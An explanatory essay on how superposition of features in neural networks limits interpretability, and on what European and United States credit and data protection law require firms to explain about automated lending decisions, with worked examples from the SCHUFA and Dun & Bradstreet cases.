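# What regulators can demand from interpretability when a network's features are superposed

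## Why a neural network's internal numbers cannot be read as reasons

Interpretability is the branch of computer science that tries to find out what a trained machine-learning model computes. It now matters to regulators because banks and other firms use such models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan or a job interview. Data protection law in Europe and credit law in the United States give people a right to learn why an automated decision went against them. With a traditional scorecard, the reason is easy to look up, because the card lists how many points an applicant gains for income and loses for a missed payment. A neural network has no such list. It consists of thousands to hundreds of billions of numbers, and a firm that holds the model can print them all, but the numbers are not labeled with meanings, and in many networks a single number does not have just one meaning.

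### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For an applicant with an income of 3, in tens of thousands, and two missed payments, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 computes 1.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.3, so it outputs 0. A second neuron with weights −0.2 and 0.8 and no bias outputs 1.0. Neurons that work on the same inputs form a layer, and the list of their outputs for one input, here (0, 1.0), is the layer's activation. The next layer takes that list as its input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the final output fits the examples, and nobody assigns a meaning to any neuron.

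An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as an activation of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. The furrier the thing in the input, the further its activation lies along the furriness direction. To read a feature, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the products. The result is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed.

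*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives a good reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the current layer's outputs, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. The paper also describes the simpler case in which each feature lies along the axis of one neuron. Some image classifiers come close to this, with neurons that respond to curves and little else, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

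### Five features in two dimensions

Features stored in directions at right angles to one another do not interfere. A plane has room for two such directions, and a layer of 4,000 neurons has room for 4,000, but a language model might benefit from a separate feature for every person ever mentioned in writing. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. This is worthwhile because most such features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from nearly every input. Very little text refers to Martin Luther King, for example, so a feature for him would seldom interfere with other sparse features.

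To demonstrate the effect, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to draw. Its input x is an invented list of n features. Each is zero with a probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, fewer than n, by computing h = Wx, where W is a table of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. A second step rebuilds the list from those m numbers alone:

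x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here, multiplying by Wᵀ gives a reading along each feature's direction, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x′ and x, with more weight on the more important features. Because the researchers invented the features, they could compare them with what the network stored, which nobody can do for a real model.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and left out the fifth. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

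In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is an arrow of length 1 along direction 1. A reading along direction 1 correctly gives 1, but a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° = 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives cos 144° = −0.81. These nonzero readings for absent features are called interference. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, and the bias can remove the positive ones. If all five arrows grow to a length of about 1.20 and the bias subtracts 0.45 from every reading, feature 1 reads 1 and the rest read 0. The trained networks showed both adjustments. The correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. At half strength, the same settings give 0.28 instead of 0.5.

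Interference gets worse when several features are present together, which happens in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, about 26% at 80%, and all inputs with no sparsity. The pentagon therefore causes less error as the features become rarer. The ReLU is essential because without it negative interference would add as much error as positive interference. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

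Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k features are present at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store m features so that a weighted sum can read each one back with a small error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also proved that weighted sums cannot do much better, whereas non-linear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. A layer can therefore store features that no weighted sum will recover accurately, so failing to read a concept this way does not prove that it is missing.

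Not every feature gets a direction, either. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model on 10,000 equally common features. Below a critical number of dimensions, the model gave some features proper directions and barely represented the others, even though all were equally useful. When some features were more common than others, the model was more likely to represent the common ones. If real networks behave the same way, a circumstance that few applicants share may have no direction of its own.

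There is decent evidence that real networks resemble the toy model, though it comes from tokens (words or pieces of words), which are only stand-ins for concepts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Such models handle more than fifty thousand tokens with activations of at most a few thousand numbers, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The average squared overlap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as the geometry predicts. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the tidy shapes would.

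The same conditions suggest where the problem may be mild. A small network that scores applications from twenty columns of data, nearly all of them filled in for every applicant, resembles the dense cases in the toy experiments and may have little superposition. A language model that reads bank statements is closer to the sparse cases. Both are neural networks, so knowing that a lender uses one is not enough to tell how much superposition to expect.

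### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Superposition makes it hard to interpret a network one number at a time. If the pentagon is drawn with direction 1 pointing right, the first of the activation's two numbers is the horizontal coordinate. At full strength, feature 1 gives a value of 1, features 2 and 5 give 0.31, and features 3 and 4 give −0.81. A value of 0.31 could therefore mean feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or feature 1 weakly active.

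Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. In another toy model, with 100 features and 40 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that neurons gradually became polysemantic as features became rarer. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were dense, but every neuron represented many when each feature appeared in only one input in a thousand. Most neurons in today's language models are polysemantic, according to a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

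Work from 2026 suggests that individual neurons are more useful to study than many researchers had concluded. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a singular or plural verb to its subject. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared single neurons with features that a second network had learned to aid interpretation. The neurons were about as easy to interpret when judged by the inputs that activated them most, but clearly harder when judged over their whole range of activation.

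In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire searched an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for groups of neurons that work together. One group of six makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after the article "an". With the six switched off, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". When the researchers kept the six, plus four neurons that are nearly always active, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, most predictions barely changed. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, however, because the others compensated, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

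So some neurons are readable some of the time, but a statement of reasons needs much more than that. A refused applicant's file may produce middling values, where neurons are hardest to interpret. The thousands of groups that Shilov and colleagues found could also account for a single layer's contribution in only 10.3% of the new texts they tested.

### One activation, two descriptions

Whole activations are ambiguous too, not just single neurons. Suppose an input contains two neighbouring features of the pentagon, both at strength 1, where direction 1 stands for missed payments and direction 2 for a short time in the current job. Their sum has length 1.62 (twice cos 36°) and points halfway between them, at 36°. A second analyst uses a different list of directions, which includes one at 36° labelled "unstable finances". That analyst would record a single feature, at strength 1.62. Both descriptions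 reproduce the activation exactly. The applicant would get two reasons from the first analyst and one from the second, and nothing in the activation shows which analyst is right.

Breaking the tie by choosing the description with fewer features, because features are sparse, gives the wrong answer here, since the input contained two. Data from many applicants can help. If missed payments often occur without the other feature, that is evidence for a direction at 0°. But if the two features usually occur together, the combined direction will seem just as natural.

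Even when people agree on the list of features, the same activation can sometimes be read in more than one way. The five arrows of a regular pentagon add up to zero, so raising all five features by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Features 1 and 2 at strength 0.5, with the others absent, produce the same two numbers as features 1 and 2 at strength 1 with the other three at 0.5. Two features that point in opposite directions can also cancel out, so that both seem absent when both are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that a list allows a unique answer only if it meets certain conditions, such as low overlap between any two of its directions, and that researchers poorly understand whether the lists they learn from real networks meet these conditions.

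### Explanations from outside and from inside

Superposition does not affect explanations that use only a model's inputs and outputs, because the inputs, such as the columns of an application form, already have names. A tester can score an application, raise the income by 5,000 and score it again. The difference shows how the model responds to that change, however it stores its concepts. Attribution methods build on such comparisons to divide the output for one case among its inputs. Sawant and Krejčí describe the two best known: LIME varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP uses game theory to assess combinations of inputs. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the person's data would have led to a different result. These methods have other faults, for instance when inputs are correlated.

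They have less to offer when the input is free text, where a list of influential words may be a long way from a reason. They also leave the middle of the computation dark. Suppose someone asks whether a model has assembled, out of postcodes and shopping habits, an internal stand-in for ethnic origin. Changes to the inputs can give hints, but a direct answer has to come from the internals, and researchers have three main tools for that:

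- A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known property, such as an applicant's sex, from activations.
- An intervention changes or removes part of an activation and observes what happens to the output, as in the experiment with the six neurons.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list, its dictionary.

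Superposition interferes with all three methods. A probe aimed at one feature can also pick up its neighbours, like the stray 0.31 in the pentagon. An intervention can affect more than its target. Deleting everything along direction 1 also cuts the arrows of features 3 and 4 to 59% of their length, so feature 1 may not be the cause of a change in the output. A sparse autoencoder produces only one list among several that fit, which is the same problem the two analysts had.

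### What researchers dispute about the picture

Some features are not single directions, although the account so far has treated them all that way. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by some thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, report that later work has refuted the assumption that features are one-dimensional, and that the claim that all concepts have linear representations is false for at least some models. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that language models represent times and dates as circles, lines and clusters. A weaker claim, that many concepts correspond to directions well enough for practical work, has held up much better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors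 in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features over a useful range. The weaker claim supports findings about particular concepts that someone has tested, but it does not justify a regulator in assuming that an untested concept also corresponds to a direction.

A deeper disagreement is about whether a true list of features exists. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it was slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfactory formal definition and left open whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally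 valid or merely pragmatically useful".

Experiments have not pointed to a single correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that entries in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one, so neither size is obviously the right one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when they repeated the training from a different random start, learned features that matched a single neuron tended to reappear, while the rest varied much more. Two auditors could therefore apply the same method to the same model and get different lists. This is most serious for claims that a list of reasons is complete, or that a model does not use some concept. Elhage and colleagues saw listing every feature as a significant step towards ruling things out, but superposition means that counting the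 neurons, which would have been the easy way to get a full list, does not work.

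## What European law requires a firm to explain

None of the European explanation duties mentions neurons, features or superposition. The most important duty is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For a firm that uses a neural network, "logic" could mean how the result depends on the person's data or how the network computes it internally, and the courts have only partly settled which.

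### The duties in the GDPR

Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or economic situation. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) bars firms from basing any of these decisions on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless narrow exceptions apply.

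Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require a firm to inform people about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the firm collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the firm to disclose that it makes such decisions and, "at least in those cases", to give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences for the person. Firms usually provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 before any decision, so it can only be general. A person can make an Article 15 request after a decision, such as a refusal, and ask about that particular result. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

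A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but does not create a duty by itself, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, read the recital together with Article 15(1)(h) and found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

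### When a score counts as the decision

Many refusals involve two firms. A credit bureau calculates a score, and a bank or phone company uses it to decide whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, long benefited from this division of labour. According to Beata Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), banks sent refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

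On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the German lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026) divides the test into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

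The ruling places the duty to explain on the firm that runs the model, which is also best able to examine it. By the same reasoning, a company whose language model reads bank statements and sends lenders a risk rating could owe applicants an explanation, even though the company itself never refuses anyone a loan. It probably would not owe one if a loan officer considers the rating among other factors and often departs from it.

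### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the decision. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had forecast her behaviour.

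The decision became final, but CK still got nothing. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had met its obligation, although the company had sent her no further information. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to specify what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who named four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that the company had processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
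- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had given CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone between two ages gets the same number of points.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check these items, which would require the company to supply a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

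The information CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It observed that a right of access would be useless if firms could satisfy it with incorrect information, and asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" had to include.

### What the Court of Justice required

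The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held in paragraph 58 that the person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to help the person contest the decision.

Under paragraph 59, a firm cannot satisfy the duty by overwhelming the person with detail, whether it merely sends a complex mathematical formula or describes every step of the computation. The second item on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. A lender that printed out all the weights of its neural network would fail for the same reason, even though the printout would describe the model completely and accurately. In paragraph 60 the Court relied on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities,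 who advise firms to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and do not necessarily expect them to disclose the full algorithm.

Under paragraph 61, the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the firm used, however complicated the operations are. So a lender cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its network stores overlapping features that nobody can read. The lender chose the model, and it must give the applicant an explanation that is true and intelligible.

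Under paragraph 62, the national court could find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month. This is a counterfactual explanation, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. But the Court mentioned this form only as one possibility that the Vienna court could accept, so a firm cannot assume that one such sentence will always be enough.

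The sentence about €300 also shows why paragraphs 61 and 62 are both needed. It could be true of a model that also used the applicant's postcode, and the applicant would not learn that from it. A different postcode might also have led to approval. Paragraph 61 would require the lender to disclose that it used the postcode, whether or not the counterfactual mentions it.

Paragraph 65 deals with the contradiction between CK's good score and the operator's refusal. If the profiling that the operator relied on gave a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, the company must explain how the actual result came about. It cannot explain a separate, simpler calculation instead. This part of the judgment probably matters most in practice for neural networks, because firms often explain complex models with simpler ones. Even if the simpler model is generally a good guide to the complex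 one, the firm needs evidence that it was a good guide in the case at hand.

CK did not get everything the expert had proposed. According to paragraph 63, her right to check that her input data were correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which guarantee access to the data themselves. The Court's formal answer includes no separate right to verify the explanation, and the Court did not order the company to give her the list of other scores.

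### Trade secrets

A data protection authority or a court may be able to verify the explanation instead. Under paragraphs 74 to 76 of the judgment, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the outcome of a case-by-case balancing in advance.

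The firm has to hand over in this procedure only the information it would otherwise owe to the person. The procedure does not give authorities a general right to inspect a model's internals. Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR separately entitles them to all the information they need for their tasks, which is potentially much broader. The firm can keep a secret from the applicant but not from everyone, so a false explanation is riskier than it was when a claim of secrecy ended the matter.

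### The German judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied these rules to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026 in four nearly identical judgments, I ZR 227/25 to 230/25. In the leading case, SCHUFA had sent a man a letter in October 2023 with a table of every score it had given companies about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating for each type of data. According to Pfitzer, the probabilities for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The letter also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%.

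Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, describes how the system works. SCHUFA compares a person's data with statistical groups of people who had similar profiles in the past. It sorts the data into types:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses;
- past payment defaults;
- credit activity in the previous year;
- the amount of credit in use;
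- the length of the credit history;
- in some cases, address data.

The parties disagreed about how much each type contributed to the scores.

The court found that the letter would not be enough if the scores counted as automated decisions. SCHUFA had listed the types of data and rated each one on a scale from "++" to "–". It would also have to explain the criteria behind those ratings, how it weights the types of data against one another, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores for the same person. Following the Court of Justice, the judges did not require a complex formula or an account of every step. They also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected secret.

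"Weighting" is simple in a system that adds up points, because each type of data has a fixed share. In a neural network, the effect of one piece of data can depend on all the others. A missed payment might cost 40 points for someone with a short credit history and 5 points for someone with a long one. A firm could report either the average effect over many people or the effect for a particular applicant. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the effect in their own case, but a firm that reported only the average could still claim to have explained its weighting.

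SCHUFA nonetheless won all four appeals. That day, taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) led with the news that SCHUFA must become more transparent, while ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) led with the court overturning the earlier rulings. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had erred by ordering SCHUFA to explain its weighting without asking whether any score had harmed the claimants. The Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation of the calculation exists only if a company relied heavily on the score when deciding about a contract.

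The Dresden court now has to examine this for each score and establish whether SCHUFA ever passes on the base score. SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only to inform the person it describes. If so, no one else can have relied on it, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it.

Claimants can now prove their case more easily. They need to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision rested mainly on the score, and SCHUFA has to show otherwise. The judges expressly departed from six regional courts that had demanded more. They rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

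Hubrig welcomes this presumption but calls the rest of the outcome a serious mistake. Hubrig argues that the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, because people cannot see how the scoring works until they have lost a loan or a flat. The criticism is fair for individual scores. It has less force when a firm makes its own automated decisions, since Articles 13 and 14 require the firm to describe their logic in general terms before it refuses anyone.

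Two of the Dresden court's phrases also failed because they were too vague. One referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", the other to the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is for a lender. The claimants may now reword both requests. A legislator might easily choose the first phrase, but it doesn't specify how many criteria a firm must name or how it should measure their influence. On the second, the court held that the GDPR gives people no right to information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model. A person can therefore learn how SCHUFA weighted the data without learning whether the score predicts anything.

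### Newer duties in credit and AI law

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) contains a duty specifically for lenders, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to help assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Consumers can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, disclose that it used automated processing.

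This duty covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also applies when only part of the process is automated. A bank whose staff approve every refusal by hand would still have to explain the model they consulted, regardless of how strongly they relied on it.

Because this is a directive, consumers depend on national law to carry it out. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for member states to pass the necessary laws. Germany missed it, since this committee report on the German bill dates from April 2026. The German parliament also passed a new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, on 17 April 2026, according to a government answer in the Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). The rule took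 effect on the same day as the new credit rules. The October judgments concern letters from 2023, so they do not settle what SCHUFA owes people under section 37a.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and for selecting job applicants. A person affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

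The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer may have bought the system from a supplier and have no access to its internals. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. It will therefore matter most outside consumer credit, in cases where a human makes the final decision, such as a recruiter choosing from a ranked list.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moves the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Whether the right to an explanation moved with them depends on the amended Article 113, which sets the dates. The European Commission originally proposed to delay only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that proposal it would already apply. However, Article 6,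 which makes a system high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A firm could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A regulator who wants to use Article 86 earlier should check the consolidated text and expect that argument.

Another Commission proposal, from November 2025, would reword Article 22 of the GDPR, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would leave in place the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h).

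### Whether any duty reaches inside the model

The duties differ in how much they require about the person's data, the result and the system:

| Duty | The person's data | The result | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | What kinds of data the firm holds, if it got them elsewhere | Significance and likely consequences | The logic involved, in general terms |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which data the firm used | How the firm arrived at it | The procedure and principles actually applied |
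| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Not specified | The assessment, and its effects on the decision | The logic and risks of the automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not specified | The main elements of the decision | Its role in the procedure |

Only the entries in the last column could require an account of internal features, and none does so expressly. The system's "role" under the AI Act means whether it ranked, scored or decided, which a deployer can describe without examining the model's internals. "Logic" and "procedure" are less clear, and "actually applied" can be read in two ways.

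On a functional reading of the law, the firm must explain how the result depends on the person's data. It must state which data the model used, how much they mattered and what would have changed the outcome, and all of this must be true of the model that made the decision. On a mechanism reading, the firm must also accurately explain how the model got from the data to the result, including any important concepts it formed on the way.

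Suppose two lenders have networks that give exactly the same score to every possible applicant. In the first network, postcode and shopping data affect the score directly. The second combines them into an internal stand-in for ethnic origin, then lowers the score on that basis. Because the scores never differ, any functional account of one network, however thorough, is equally true of the other. Only the mechanism reading would require the second lender to mention the stand-in.

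Some of the Court of Justice's language favours the view that a firm must explain the mechanism behind a decision. Paragraph 57 refers to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" as well as of the result, so a firm that explains only the result appears to have met only part of the requirement. The ban on basing decisions on sensitive data also gives a refused applicant a reason to care whether an internal feature stands in for such data, although the Court did not consider whether a feature could itself count as sensitive data.

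Paragraphs 59 to 62 better support the functional reading. In them, the Court rejected a step-by-step description and asked for an account of which data the firm used. Most importantly, it accepted that information about how changes in the data would alter the result might be sufficient. That information describes no internal step, so it could not be sufficient if the law always required an account of the mechanism.

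The Court may not have noticed the choice, because CK's case did not require one. The expert's list refers to factors, a value for each factor and intervals that share a value, which suggests something close to a traditional scorecard. With a scorecard, a person who knows how each answer changes the total also knows the mechanism. The two readings differ in practice only for models such as neural networks, so paragraph 62 is weaker evidence about such models than it first appears.

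The German judgments come closest to requiring a firm to explain intermediate steps, since SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind its rating of each type of data. But SCHUFA had defined those types and given the ratings in its own letter. A network's intermediate values don't come with names, and two analysts can derive different lists of features from the same activation, as in the pentagon example. If a court ordered a lender to disclose "the features actually applied", two competent experts might give different answers.

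Firms can already satisfy a more modest version of the mechanism reading. A lender can truthfully state that a language model reads the applicant's bank statements and produces a risk rating, that a second model combines the rating with income and payment history, and that the lender refuses anyone below a fixed threshold. This explanation describes a procedure the lender actually applied and shows the applicant where a mistake could have occurred, and it requires no interpretability research.

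For now, the functional reading, with an outline of this kind, is the safer basis for enforcement. It fits the judgment as a whole, and an authority can test the resulting explanation against the model's behaviour. Under either reading, a firm cannot rely on a plausible rationale that an employee or a language model writes afterwards without checking it against the model that made the decision. An applicant who suspects that a network has inferred their ethnic origin can still argue for the mechanism reading, but no European text specifies what evidence from inside the model would settle that dispute.

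## What United States credit law requires a lender to explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age. It also entitles applicants to the "specific reasons" when a lender refuses credit, revokes it, changes the terms of an existing account or declines to lend roughly the amount they asked for. Congress created this right in 1976.

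A lender owes a rejected applicant the same statement of reasons whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Unlike the claimants against SCHUFA, American applicants therefore don't have to prove that someone relied heavily on a score.

### The notice to a refused applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it can either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal ones. A lender cannot simply refer to its internal policies or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Presumably, it also cannot simply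 write that its network's predicted probability of default was too high.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system made the decision, the lender can name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every one that was a principal reason. It must name the actual factor even if the applicant would not see the connection with creditworthiness. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

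The lender does not have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With a scorecard, most people can guess that the residence was too short. A neural network might lower one applicant's score for a short residence and another's for a long one, depending on the rest of the file, so an applicant given that reason could be unable to tell which was the problem.

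Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. That advice is sensible for a scorecard with ten factors, but a network might spread a refusal over 200 inputs, with the four largest accounting for only 12% of the shortfall. The lender could truthfully name all four and still leave most of the refusal unexplained. The commentary does not specify how large an effect must be to make a factor "principal".

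Some lenders decide in stages. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons for refusal must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage but a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls between passing and failing and the officer refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both. A lender that refuses automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must name that fact.

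These rules are harder to apply when a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes a risk rating to a second model. "Bank statement rating" is probably too vague a reason for the lender to give, even though the second model did score the rating. Under the commentary, a lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts must name the debts, and disclosing that it used a credit report is not enough. By the same logic, the lender would have to find out what in the bank statements lowered the rating.

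### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The average can come either from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or from all applicants. The choice can change the reasons, as in this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 80:

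| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 18 | 21 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 65 | 82 | 101 |

Compared with people who barely passed, this applicant fell furthest short on length of credit history (10 points) and payment history (4 points). Compared with everyone, the applicant fell furthest short on payment history (15 points) and the share of the credit limit in use (12 points). A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully name either pair. The applicant could not learn from either pair how to get approved. Ten more points for length of credit history would bring the total to 75, which is still too low for approval.

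Lenders can use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This standard is difficult to apply to a neural network, because the approved methods need separate points for each factor and the network has none. A lender can calculate substitute points with an attribution method such as SHAP, but it has no results from the approved methods to check them against. An examiner can still ask which group of applicants the lender used for comparison, because the results can depend heavily on that choice, as they do with the scorecard.

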